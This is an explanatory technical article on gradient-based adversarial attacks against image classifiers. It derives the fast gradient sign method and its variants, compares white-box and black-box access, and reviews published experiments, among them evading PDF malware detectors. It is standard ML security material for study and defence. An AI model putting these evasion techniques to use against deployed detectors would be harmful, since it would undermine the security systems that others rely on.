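# Gradient-based adversarial attacks: the fast gradient sign method, Jacobian saliency maps and the need for white-box access

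## What does the attacker look for, and what is white-box access?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly and on purpose so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. The classic case is a photograph: a person sees no difference between the original and the altered copy, yet an image classifier gives them different labels. The difference between the altered input and the original is the perturbation. The standard way to find one uses calculus. A neural network is, almost everywhere, a differentiable function of its input, and the derivatives show which small changes to the input push the output towards a wrong answer. The fast gradient sign method, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack and projected gradient descent all work this way. Security researchers class them as evasion attacks, because the attacker leaves the trained model alone and alters only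 what goes into it. (Someone who tampers with the training data instead carries out a poisoning attack.)

### A classifier and its two gradients

A classifier takes in a list of numbers, the features $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$. In a greyscale image each feature is the brightness of one pixel, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. From these the network computes one score per class; the scores are the logits, which Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write as $Z(x)$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities,

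$$F(x)_i = \frac{e^{Z(x)_i}}{\sum_j e^{Z(x)_j}},$$

and the label $C(x)$ is the class with the highest probability. Logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1, for example, become probabilities of about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10, so the label is the first class.

The loss $J(\theta, x, y)$ is a single number that measures how badly the network does on input $x$ when the correct class is $y$. The parameters $\theta$ are all the weights and biases set by training. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct class. In the example, it is 0.42 if the first class is correct and 1.42 if the second is.

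Training holds the images fixed and uses the gradient of this loss with respect to the parameters, $\nabla_\theta J$, to adjust each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker instead holds the parameters fixed and computes the input gradient, $\nabla_x J$, which has one entry per pixel. Backpropagation computes both gradients by applying the chain rule backwards through the layers, and for the input gradient it continues to the pixels.

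A linear classifier for four-pixel images shows the difference. Its score $g(x) = w \cdot x + b$ is the logit of class A minus the logit of class B, so a positive score means class A. With weights $w = (1, -2, 2, 0)$ and bias $b = -0.4$, the image $x = (0.5, 0.2, 0.6, 0.3)$ scores 0.9. The derivatives of $g$ with respect to the weights are the pixel values, while the derivatives with respect to the pixels are the weights. An attacker who wants class B has to lower the score, and the signs of the weights show how: darken the first and third pixels, brighten the second and ignore the fourth. The derivatives with respect to the pixels are the same for every image in a linear model, but in a neural network they change from one input to the next, so the attacker has to recompute them each time.

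### Two ways to state the problem

One version of the attacker's problem asks for the smallest perturbation $r$ that changes the class:

$$\min_r \|r\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(x+r) \neq C(x), \quad x + r \in [0,1]^n.$$

The last condition keeps every pixel within the legal range. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, define the robustness of a classifier at the point $x$ as the answer to this question, with the size of $r$ as its Euclidean length. The other version fixes a budget $\epsilon$ beforehand and asks for the highest loss within it:

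$$\max_r J(\theta, x+r, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|r\| \le \epsilon, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^n.$$

Solving the first version exactly gives a distance for each image. Solving the second shows whether the attack succeeds at the chosen $\epsilon$, which gives an error rate over many images. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017, originally 2013) preferred the second version because a defender can shift the threshold slightly to defeat an input that only just crosses the decision boundary. A sensible attacker therefore goes as far past the boundary as the budget allows.

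An attacker raises the loss to make the network misclassify an input, but with three or more classes, a higher loss doesn't always mean a wrong answer. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.45 and another class 0.50, its answer is wrong and the loss is 0.80. If it gives the correct class 0.36 and two other classes 0.32 each, its answer is right, although the loss is higher, at 1.02. In practice, raising the loss usually produces errors, but the attacker's choice of which function to increase can affect the result.

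Both versions need a measure of the perturbation's size, and three are common. The L-infinity size is the largest change to any feature. The L2 size is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared changes. The L0 size is the number of features that change. Each perturbation in the table takes the four-pixel score from 0.9 to exactly 0, the boundary between A and B. Any further change in the same direction gives class B.

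| Change to the four pixels | L-infinity | L2 | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.18, +0.18, −0.18, 0) | 0.18 | 0.31 | 3 |
| (−0.10, +0.20, −0.20, 0) | 0.20 | 0.30 | 3 |
| (0, +0.45, 0, 0) | 0.45 | 0.45 | 1 |

The first row is the smallest possible perturbation by L-infinity, the second is the smallest by L2, and no perturbation is smaller than the third by L0. Which perturbation is smallest therefore depends on the measure, and different measures lead to visibly different attacks. The fast gradient sign method limits L-infinity size and makes a faint change over the whole image, while the Jacobian attack limits L0 size and makes a strong change to a few pixels. The measured size can also depend on the number of pixels in the image. A change of 0.1 to every pixel has an L2 size of 0.2 on four pixels and 2.8 on the 784 pixels of a small handwritten digit, but its L-infinity size is 0.1 in both.

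None of the three distances tracks human perception well. Carlini and Wagner concede that no distance measures perceptual similarity perfectly, and they use these three because earlier work did. Outside images, a different measure may be more natural. In spam filtering, for instance, the attacker may be limited by how many words can change before the message loses its meaning.

The formulas above describe an untargeted attack, in which any wrong class will do. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks one wrong class $t$ and requires $C(x+r) = t$. The attacker then uses the input gradient with the opposite sign, to lower the loss computed for $t$ rather than raise the loss computed for the correct class. Targeted attacks are harder, and the added difficulty depends on $t$, so Carlini and Wagner report results for a random target, the easiest target and the most difficult one. The survey *Wild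 Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) instead uses "targeted" for an attack on a specific set of samples or users, and calls an attack that aims at a chosen wrong class "error-specific".

### What the attacker knows

Every formula so far contains the model itself, which an attacker may not have. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current edition of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy AI 100-2, distinguishes three levels of attacker knowledge. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the training data, architecture and hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate). A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals and can at most submit inputs and read the outputs, which may be confidence scores or only a label. A grey-box attacker is between the two, and may, for example,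 know the architecture but not the parameters, or have the model and its parameters but not the training data.

The second of those examples doesn't fit gradient-based attacks well, because they don't use the training data. The gradient $\nabla_x J$ depends only on the input, the label and $\theta$, so an attacker who has the model and its parameters can compute it. Vassilev and colleagues implicitly accept this in their chapter on evasion, where they use "white-box" to mean full knowledge of the architecture and parameters. Carlini and Wagner use the term the same way. This narrower sense is the useful one for gradient-based attacks, where white-box access means knowing the architecture and parameters well enough to run the model and differentiate it.

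Authors define grey-box access differently. Biggio and Roli's typical grey-box attacker knows the features and the kind of learning algorithm, but does not have the training data or the trained parameters. That attacker cannot compute the true input gradient and has to train a substitute model. The NIST examples include both this attacker and one who has the exact gradient, so a claim about "grey-box attacks" is hard to interpret unless the reader knows which attacker is meant. Biggio and Roli also doubt that any attacker has zero knowledge. Anyone who attacks an image classifier knows at least that the features are pixels, and can guess from the task what sort of pictures the developers trained it on.

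White-box access is a strong assumption, and Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical kind. They say the white-box case is still worth studying because it tests a system against the worst-case adversary.

### The first gradient-based attacks

Attacks on classifiers predate the deep networks that made them famous. Biggio and Roli trace the field to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, followed shortly by Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen word changes could get an email past a linear spam filter. In 2013, two groups independently introduced gradient methods for attacking non-linear models, both assuming white-box access.

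Biggio and colleagues studied detectors with two classes, malicious and legitimate, and a differentiable score $g(x)$ that is high for malicious inputs. They derived the input gradient for support vector machines (classifiers that separate two classes with as wide a margin as possible) and for a neural network with one hidden layer. Their algorithm steps against the gradient, returns to the edge of the allowed region whenever a step leaves it, and stops once the objective no longer falls. This is essentially projected gradient descent, which later became the standard multi-step attack. In a test on handwritten digits, they made a linear support vector machine trained on 100 images misclassify a 3 as a 7, though the altered digit hardly looked like a 7. The total change was at most 5,000 grey levels across 784 pixels, an average of at most about 6 levels out of 255 per pixel.

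Their more serious test used malware in PDF files. The detectors counted how often each of about 100 keywords occurred in a file. The attacker could add keywords but not remove any, since removal tends to corrupt the file. When the detectors were set to wrongly flag 0.5% of harmless files, adding 5 to 10 keywords was almost always enough to get a malicious file past a linear support vector machine. Because the gradient of a linear score is constant, the attacker added the same keyword each time.

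The neural networks seemed much harder to evade because their output was nearly flat around most malicious files, so the descent stalled after a few steps or never started. The gradient contains the factor $g(x)(1-g(x))$, which is about 0.001 when the network is 99.9% sure. Biggio and colleagues evaded the networks far more often when they added a second term to the objective that drew the file towards known harmless ones, which showed that much of the apparent robustness was due to the search failing. They also tested attackers who lacked the model and trained a substitute on 100 files. Without the extra term, these attackers did only slightly worse than those with the model, an early case of an attack transferring from one model to another.

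Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term "adversarial example" and worked with deep image classifiers. They posed the smallest-perturbation problem in its targeted form, with L2 as the measure. Since the exact problem is hard to solve, they replaced the condition on the label with a penalty and minimised

$$c\,|r| + J(\theta, x + r, t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x + r \in [0,1]^n.$$

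The constant $c$ sets how heavily a large perturbation is penalised. If $c$ is too high, $r$ is too small to change the label, and if it is too low, the label changes but $r$ is larger than necessary. So they searched for the right $c$, solving the problem again for each value. (They describe this as a search for the minimum $c$, but in their printed formula the largest $c$ that still changes the label gives the smallest perturbation.) They used box-constrained L-BFGS, which keeps pixel values within their limits. L-BFGS uses recent gradients to estimate the curvature of the function, so it takes better steps than plain gradient descent. Because the loss of a neural network is not convex, the result is an approximation to the closest adversarial example.

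On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues reduced the accuracy of two small networks to zero with a root-mean-square change of about 0.06 per pixel. Larger random noise, of size 0.1, caused no errors in the same networks. With noise of size 1, which made the digits hardly readable to a person, a network still classified 51% of them correctly. The direction of the perturbation therefore matters much more than its size, and random sampling almost never finds a direction that causes errors. On AlexNet, a large photograph classifier from 2012, an average change of 0.0065 over 64 examples, or under 2 levels on the 0–255 scale, was enough to cause misclassification. The altered images in the paper's illustration were all classified as "ostrich".

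The method was slow because each image needed a full optimisation for every trial value of $c$, and each optimisation needed many gradients. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues timed it on a 2015 laptop at more than 2 seconds per image for a small digit network and more than 50 seconds for a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. A single gradient step took 10 milliseconds on the first network and 180 milliseconds on the second. An attacker altering one image can easily wait a minute, but researchers also wanted to train networks on adversarial examples, which become outdated as the parameters change. At 2 seconds each, generating examples for one pass over the 60,000 MNIST training images takes about 33 hours, compared with 10 minutes at 10 milliseconds each. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) gives this slowness as the reason such training had not been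 practical. It introduced the fast gradient sign method, which needs one gradient per image.

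## How does the fast gradient sign method work?

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) needs only one gradient because it finds the best perturbation for a linear approximation of the loss, rather than for the loss itself. The approximation has the same value and slopes as the loss at the original image. Because it is linear, a simple formula gives the best perturbation without a search.

### Deriving the step

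Suppose the attacker may change each feature by at most $\epsilon$ and wants the highest possible loss. Write $g = \nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)$ for the input gradient at the original image, with one entry $g_i$ per pixel. If the perturbation $r$ is small, the first-order Taylor approximation gives

$$J(\theta, x + r, y) \approx J(\theta, x, y) + \sum_i g_i r_i.$$

The first term on the right is fixed, so the attacker has to make the sum as large as possible. The L-infinity limit applies to each pixel separately: $|r_i| \le \epsilon$, and changing one pixel uses up none of another pixel's allowance. The attacker can therefore treat the pixels one at a time. Where $g_i$ is positive, the best choice is $r_i = \epsilon$. Where it is negative, the best choice is $r_i = -\epsilon$. Either way the pixel adds $\epsilon |g_i|$ to the loss. Where $g_i$ is zero, the pixel makes no difference, and the sign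 function, which is 0 there, leaves it alone. Put together, this gives

$$r = \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)), \qquad \text{predicted gain} = \epsilon \sum_i |g_i| = \epsilon \|g\|_1.$$

The sum of absolute values, $\|g\|_1$, is the L1 norm of the gradient.

We can check the method on the four-pixel classifier from the previous section. Its weights are $(1, -2, 2, 0)$. The image belongs to class A, so the loss rises as the score falls, and the signs of the loss gradient with respect to the input are $(-, +, -, 0)$. With $\epsilon = 0.18$, the step is $(-0.18, +0.18, -0.18, 0)$, which lowers the score from 0.9 to exactly 0. The earlier table listed this same perturbation as the smallest by L-infinity.

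The sign function discards the size of each derivative, so a pixel with a derivative of 0.001 moves as far as one with a derivative of 10. Under an L-infinity limit, the attacker gains nothing by moving a pixel less than the limit allows. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, give the general rule that the first-order increase in the loss is $\epsilon$ times the dual norm of the gradient, which is the L1 norm for an L-infinity limit and the L2 norm for an L2 limit. With an L2 limit, the best perturbation points along the gradient itself, so pixels with larger derivatives move further. They add that the approximation is exact only for infinitely small perturbations. The curvature of the loss could matter more for real ones, although the first-order term dominated in their experiments.

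### The algorithm

1. Run the network on $x$ and compute the loss for the correct class $y$ (the forward pass).
2. Backpropagate the loss to the pixels, with the parameters held fixed (the backward pass).
3. Replace each derivative with its sign: $-1$, $0$ or $+1$.
4. Multiply by $\epsilon$ and add the result to $x$.
5. Clip every pixel to the valid range, so that $x^{adv} = \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\big(x + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))\big)$.

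The clipped image is still the best one for the linear approximation, because each pixel moves as far in the useful direction as $\epsilon$ and the valid pixel range allow. Clipping reduces the gain, though, because a black pixel can't get any darker. The effect is largest on MNIST digits, where over 80% of the pixels in an average image are exactly 0 or 1, according to *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017). The formula in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* has no clipping, and CleverHans, a widely used library of attacks, offers it as an option, so two people running FGSM on MNIST at the same $\epsilon$ may be testing different images.

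Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) point out in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* that the method does not guarantee a misclassification, so the attacker has to run the network again on the altered image to check whether the attack worked.

The units of $\epsilon$ often cause confusion. Inkawhich (2018), in *Adversarial Example Generation*, a tutorial for the PyTorch software library, attacks a small convolutional network whose input pixels are standardised by subtracting 0.1307 and dividing by 0.3081. The tutorial states $\epsilon$ on the original 0–1 scale, so the attack code first undoes the standardisation, then adds the perturbation, clips, and standardises again. Adding 0.1 directly to the standardised values would change the actual pixels by only about 0.03. Inkawhich also puts the network in evaluation mode, which turns off dropout (the random removal of units during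 training), so that the gradient is computed on the same network that will classify the altered image.

### An example with 784 pixels

For example, a linear model might have two classes and 784 inputs, one for each pixel of an MNIST digit, with every weight either 0.05 or −0.05. Two classes need only a single logit $z$, and the probability of the true class is $1/(1+e^{-z})$. On one image $z$ is 2, so the true class has a probability of 0.88. In this example, no pixel is close enough to black or white for clipping to matter.

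At $\epsilon = 0.1$, FGSM moves each pixel by 0.1 in the direction that lowers the logit. Each change lowers the logit by $0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.005$, so changing all 784 pixels lowers it by 3.92, from 2 to −1.92. The probability of the true class drops to 0.13, and the model picks the wrong class.

Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. If each pixel moves up or down by 0.1 at random, each still shifts the logit by 0.005, but about half of the shifts raise the logit and half lower it. The total shift has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $0.005 \times \sqrt{784} = 0.14$. To change the label, the noise would have to lower the logit by more than 14 standard deviations. Yet the two perturbations are the same size by every measure in the previous section, with an L-infinity size of 0.1, an L2 size of 2.8 and an L0 size of 784.

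The smallest $\epsilon$ that brings this logit to zero is $2 / (784 \times 0.05) = 2/39.2$, or about 0.051, which is about 13 grey levels out of 255.

In the same example, the predicted gain is far too small. The loss starts at 0.13. Each of its derivatives has magnitude $0.05 \times (1 - 0.88)$, or about 0.006, so the L1 norm of the gradient is about 4.67 and the predicted gain is 0.47. The loss rises to 2.06, a gain of 1.93, because it gets steeper as the probability of the true class falls. FGSM still finds the best possible perturbation, because the logit is linear in the pixels and the loss rises whenever the logit falls, so the signs of the derivatives are right. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* points out that FGSM is exact for logistic regression, the standard linear model for two classes. In a deep network the logits are also nonlinear in the pixels, so some of the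 signs can be wrong over the length of the step.

### The original experiments

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy) tested the attack on several kinds of model. A softmax classifier is a linear model with one set of weights per class. In a maxout network, each hidden unit outputs the largest of several linear functions of its inputs. A radial basis function (RBF) network responds strongly only to inputs close to a stored point. The table gives the error rates on FGSM images, and the average confidence in the wrong answers where the paper reports it.

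| Data | Model | $\epsilon$ | Error rate | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Softmax classifier | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| MNIST | Maxout network | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| MNIST | Shallow RBF network | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |
| MNIST, 3s and 7s only | Logistic regression | 0.25 | 99% | not given |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional maxout network | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

These models did well on unaltered images. The logistic regression got 1.6% of unaltered 3s and 7s wrong, and a maxout network of the same kind got 0.94% of unaltered digits wrong. The RBF network made many mistakes, but unlike the others, it had low confidence when it was wrong. Its confidence fell from an average of 60.6% on clean digits to almost zero on the ones it got wrong, so a user could have noticed the problem.

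The logistic regression model is linear, so its gradient has the same signs for every 3. One fixed pattern of lighter and darker pixels therefore works as the attack on all the 3s, and the reverse pattern works on all the 7s. To a person, the pattern looks unrelated to the difference between a 3 and a 7.

Goodfellow and colleagues also tested two models that might have resisted the attack. The first was a multi-prediction deep Boltzmann machine, a generative model trained to represent what digits look like as well as to tell them apart. The attack raised its error rate from 0.88% to 97.5% at $\epsilon = 0.25$. The second was an ensemble of twelve maxout networks that classified images by averaging its members' predictions. It misclassified 91.1% of the images when they computed the perturbation against the whole ensemble, and 87.9% when they computed it against just one member.

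The paper's best-known picture is a photograph of a panda. GoogLeNet, a network trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs, classified the original correctly but labelled the altered copy a gibbon. Here $\epsilon$ was 0.007, which according to the caption corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image file can store, after GoogLeNet converts pixels to real numbers. That step would be about 0.004 on a 0–1 scale, so the network's inputs presumably cover a range nearly twice as wide. The change to the panda photograph is invisible, but this is a single image, and the paper gives no error rate for GoogLeNet.

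Two years later, Kurakin and colleagues ran FGSM against Inception v3, a successor of GoogLeNet, on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Even at $\epsilon = 2$ on the 0–255 scale, the attack cut the network's accuracy by half. Raising $\epsilon$ to 32 made little further difference. Accuracy then fell slowly to almost zero at 128, by which point people couldn't recognise the images either. A companion paper, *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016), reports error rates of about 63% to 69% for the whole range from 2 to 32. The larger perturbations probably added so few errors because the gradient at the original image is a poor guide to the loss further away. Attacks with repeated steps avoid this weakness by recomputing the gradient at each step.

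On MNIST the size of $\epsilon$ matters much more. The accuracy of Inkawhich's network fell from 98.7% on clean digits to 90.6% at $\epsilon = 0.1$, 55.8% at 0.2, 32.5% at 0.25 and 16.5% at 0.3. Its error rate at 0.25 was 67.5%, compared with 89.4% for the maxout network. Tramèr and colleagues found a similar spread across four ordinary MNIST networks of different designs, where FGSM produced error rates from 64.7% to 92.4%. A success rate for FGSM therefore means little without the network, the value of $\epsilon$ and the pixel scale.

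### Is the perturbation invisible?

An $\epsilon$ of 0.25 on the 0–1 scale is 64 grey levels out of 255. On an MNIST digit it turns much of the black background visibly grey and dims parts of the strokes. Inkawhich says the changes start to show at 0.15 and are quite evident at 0.3, though people can still read the digits.

Goodfellow and colleagues defend the large value in a footnote. MNIST images are nearly binary, since each pixel roughly records ink or no ink, so a classifier ought to cope with any change that leaves ink distinguishable from paper. People read the altered digits without difficulty. This is a fair standard for showing that a network makes mistakes a person would not. But it only requires the digits to stay legible, so the MNIST error rates don't measure the effect of perturbations too small to see.

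The near-binary pixels also make the perturbation easy to remove. Tramèr and colleagues found that only 6% of the pixels in an average digit have values between 0.2 and 0.8. With $\epsilon$ at most 0.3, no other pixel can cross the midpoint of 0.5, so rounding each pixel to black or white undoes the attack on at least 94% of them. With rounding added, an ordinary convolutional network had an error rate of at most 11.4%, even against a multi-step white-box attack. They know of no comparably simple way to clean up photographs, so MNIST results can mislead about how well defences work as well as how visible perturbations are.

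Goodfellow and colleagues preprocessed the CIFAR-10 images so that the values had a standard deviation of about 0.5. An $\epsilon$ of 0.1 is therefore about a fifth of a standard deviation, not a tenth of the range from black to white.

### Choosing a different class

FGSM as derived above is untargeted. In a targeted attack the attacker lowers the loss for the chosen class $t$, so the step changes sign:

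$$x^{adv} = x - \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, t)).$$

With only two classes, this is the same step as before, because lowering the probability of one class raises that of the other. With many classes, the two steps differ and the choice of $t$ matters.

Kurakin and colleagues proposed aiming at the class the network considers least likely for the image. Some of ImageNet's thousand categories are nearly identical, so an untargeted attack may only cause an easy and fairly harmless error, such as confusing a Siberian husky with an Alaskan malamute, an example from the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019). The least likely class is usually very different from the true one, such as an aeroplane for a picture of a dog. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, a single step towards the least likely class cut an Inception v3 network's accuracy from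 78.4% to between 27% and 31% for values of $\epsilon$ from 2 to 16. Those figures count any wrong answer, so they don't show how often the network chose the target class.

Some variants still take the sign of the gradient but differentiate a different function. The attacker can replace the true label with the network's predicted label, which gives the same step whenever the prediction is correct. The attacker can also target a random class, or increase the entropy of the output, which pushes the network towards giving every class the same probability.

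### Changing the size or the starting point

The remaining variants change how far each pixel moves or where the attacker measures the gradient. The table applies several of them to the 784-pixel model at $\epsilon = 0.1$. The logit starts at 2, so only a fall of more than 2 changes the label. In the table, $g'$ is the gradient at the randomly shifted image, $n$ is a vector of normally distributed random numbers, and $u$ is a vector of random numbers drawn uniformly between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$.

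| Variant | Perturbation | Fall in the logit |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | $\epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(g)$ | 3.92 |
| Unnormalised gradient | $\epsilon \, g$ | 0.02 |
| L2-normalised gradient | $\epsilon \, g / \lVert g \rVert_2$ | 0.14 |
| Random signs, then half a step | $\tfrac{\epsilon}{2}\mathrm{sign}(n) + \tfrac{\epsilon}{2}\mathrm{sign}(g')$ | 1.96 on average |
| Uniform random start, then a full step | $u + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(g')$, cut back to $\pm\epsilon$ | 2.94 on average |

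The unnormalised version, which *Simultaneous Adversarial Training* (2018) calls the Fast Gradient Value method, leaves out the sign function. Here $\epsilon$ multiplies the gradient instead of limiting the perturbation, so the size of the step depends on how steep the loss is. In the example, each derivative is about 0.006, so each pixel changes by only 0.0006, which has almost no effect. The higher the probability the model gives the right answer, the smaller the gradient and the weaker the attack. Goodfellow and colleagues used this kind of step to make a CIFAR-10 network detect an object in random noise, by adding a multiple of the gradient of one class's probability. One step succeeded 75.3% of the time on average over the ten classes, and 24.7% of the time for aeroplanes, the hardest class.

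A reader who learns FGSM from the CleverHans documentation may implement the unnormalised version by accident. *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri et al., 2018) gives the formula for the "fast gradient sign method" as $x + \epsilon \nabla_x J$, with no sign function. This is evidently a slip, given the method's name, but on the 784-pixel model the printed formula produces a fall of 0.02 instead of 3.92. Someone who tested a defence with it could easily conclude that the defence worked.

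Dividing the gradient by its own L2 norm gives the best step for an L2 limit, as the dual-norm rule predicts. The fall of 0.14 in the table is small only because $\epsilon$ now limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation. An L2 size of 0.1 spread evenly over 784 pixels changes each pixel by about 0.0036. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest multiplying an L-infinity limit by the square root of the number of pixels to get a comparable L2 limit. Here that gives 2.8, and the L2 step then matches FGSM exactly because all the weights have the same magnitude. The two steps differ when the weights have different magnitudes. On the four-pixel classifier, for example, the L2 step moves the first pixel half as far as the second and third.

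Kurakin and colleagues also tried dividing the gradient by the largest derivative, so that the steepest pixel moves by the full $\epsilon$ and the others by less. This stays within the L-infinity limit, but it lowers the four-pixel classifier's score by $4.5\epsilon$, compared with $5\epsilon$ for FGSM.

Tramèr and colleagues add a random start to FGSM and call the result R+FGSM. The attacker first shifts each pixel with a random sign, usually by half of $\epsilon$, then uses the rest of $\epsilon$ for a signed gradient step from the new position. With an even split, a pixel moves by the full $\epsilon$ if the two signs agree and returns to its original value if they disagree. On a linear model the random shift has no benefit. It halves the average fall shown in the table for FGSM, and the attack would change the label only a little over a quarter of the time.

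On real networks, the random shift usually helps the attack. Tramèr and colleagues compared least-likely-class steps with and without it on 10,000 ImageNet images, at an $\epsilon$ of 16 on a 256-level scale. The shift raised the error rate of an ordinary Inception v3 from 69.6% to 80.0%, that of Inception v4 from 60.2% to 70.5%, and that of Inception ResNet v2 from 50.7% to 56.3%. Since the shift takes up half of the allowed perturbation, the gradient a short distance away must be a considerably better guide than the gradient at the image itself. They conclude that the loss is less smooth close to the data. The gain was smaller on MNIST, where one ordinary network showed no change and another made slightly fewer errors with the shift (74.1%) than without it (75.7%).

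*Fast is better than free* (2020) uses a different random start, shifting each pixel by a random amount between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ before taking a full step of size $\epsilon$. *Initializing Perturbations in Multiple Directions for Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) writes out the last part of the procedure, which brings any pixel that has moved more than $\epsilon$ from its original value back to that limit. On a linear model, a pixel then ends up three quarters of $\epsilon$ from its original value on average. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) proves that a random start always lowers the expected size of the perturbation, and argues that this is why it helps, since a linear approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance. All three papers developed the technique for adversarial training, where an attack must take little enough computation to repeat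 at every update.

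## Why can one small step change the predicted class?

FGSM treats the loss as linear, and a single step often fools deep networks even though they are not linear functions. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* took this as evidence that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Szegedy and colleagues had suggested the opposite, that networks are highly nonlinear, with wrong answers in tiny pockets scattered through the input space much as the rational numbers are scattered among the real numbers. Every image would then have a pocket close by, but random sampling would almost never hit one, and one step along the gradient should rarely work either.

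### Many small changes add up

Take a linear score $w \cdot x$ with $n$ inputs, and let $m$ be the average absolute size of a weight. A perturbation that moves every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign changes the score by

$$\epsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \epsilon m n.$$

For the 784-pixel model in the previous section, this came to 3.92. No pixel changes by more than $\epsilon$, however many pixels there are, but the effects add up across pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that an 8-bit image file already discards differences smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier should not respond to changes that small. A linear classifier with enough inputs can still respond strongly if the changes all line up with its weights.

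The same reasoning applies to a deep network that is close to linear over the length of the step. Goodfellow and colleagues expect deep networks to behave this way because engineers build them from nearly linear parts, which are easier to train. For instance, a rectified linear unit (ReLU) outputs its input when the input is positive and 0 otherwise.

The formula gives growth in proportion to $n$ only if the weights stay the same size as $n$ increases, and they usually shrink. Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from $\ell^2$ Adversarial Perturbations*, describe the standard random starting weights, which have variance $1/n$, and add that weights in real networks have a similar scale. A typical starting weight has a size of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, which keeps the total input to each unit at about the same scale for any $n$. When weights shrink at this rate, the effect of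 the perturbation grows only as $\sqrt{n}$. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, 192 times as many as an MNIST digit. The shift of 3.92 would become 753 if the weights kept their size, but 54 if they shrank.

The label may or may not change, depending on how large this shift is relative to the score. If the signs of the weights are unrelated to the image, the terms $w_i x_i$ largely cancel, and the shift relative to the score grows as $\sqrt{n}$, whether or not the weights shrink. If the weights match a pattern in the image, the terms add up just as the perturbation's effects do, and the ratio doesn't grow with $n$.

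### Evidence from trained networks

Goodfellow and colleagues plotted a maxout network's ten logits for an image of a 4 as they varied $\epsilon$ along the gradient-sign direction. The logits followed visibly straight segments, and the wrong labels were stable over a wide range of $\epsilon$, which would not happen if adversarial examples lay in isolated pockets. A maxout network is piecewise linear by construction, so the segments had to be straight, and the plot is informative only because they are long. It also covers just one image. Kurakin and colleagues found that larger steps caused few extra errors on ImageNet, so a linear approximation seems to be less reliable there.

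If linearity is the cause, a less linear model should behave differently. The RBF network did, with almost no confidence in its wrong answers on FGSM images. Goodfellow and colleagues also fed 10,000 samples of random noise to several MNIST models and counted any class probability above 0.5 as an error. The maxout network made errors on 98.35% of the samples, with an average confidence of 92.8%. The softmax classifier, which is linear, made errors on 59.8%, and the RBF network made none. A linear score keeps growing with distance from the data, so the linear explanation predicts high confidence on noise. But the RBF network was a weak classifier, and when Goodfellow and colleagues tried deeper models with quadratic units, every one that resisted the attack had a high error rate on its training data.

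"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also tested whether different models make the same mistakes. The paper hypothesized that networks trained on the same task all resemble the linear classifier for that task, which would explain why they often give an adversarial example the same wrong label. In the test, a softmax classifier and an RBF network classified FGSM images computed on a deep maxout network. When the maxout network was wrong, the softmax classifier chose the same class 54.6% of the time and the RBF network 16.0%. Much of this gap arose because the models had different error rates. On images that the maxout network and the softmax classifier both got wrong, they chose the same class 84.6% of the time. The equivalent figure for the maxout and RBF networks was 54.3%.

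The difference of 30 percentage points supports the hypothesis, but 54.3% is high for a problem with ten classes. Goodfellow and colleagues think the RBF network's behaviour is partly linear, since it agreed with the softmax classifier about as often (53.6%). Another possible reason is that some digits look alike, so almost any two classifiers would confuse them in the same way. Goodfellow and colleagues accept that their hypothesis doesn't explain all the shared mistakes.

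### Is high dimension enough?

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that the score and the perturbation's effect both grow with the number of inputs. They enlarged MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200 by interpolation, added a little noise to both the small and large images, and trained a linear support vector machine on each set. Both models had an error rate of 2.7%. Making them misclassify 99% of the digits took an L2 perturbation of 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones. Both perturbations amount to a root-mean-square change of about 0.16 per pixel, although the large images have 51 times as many inputs.

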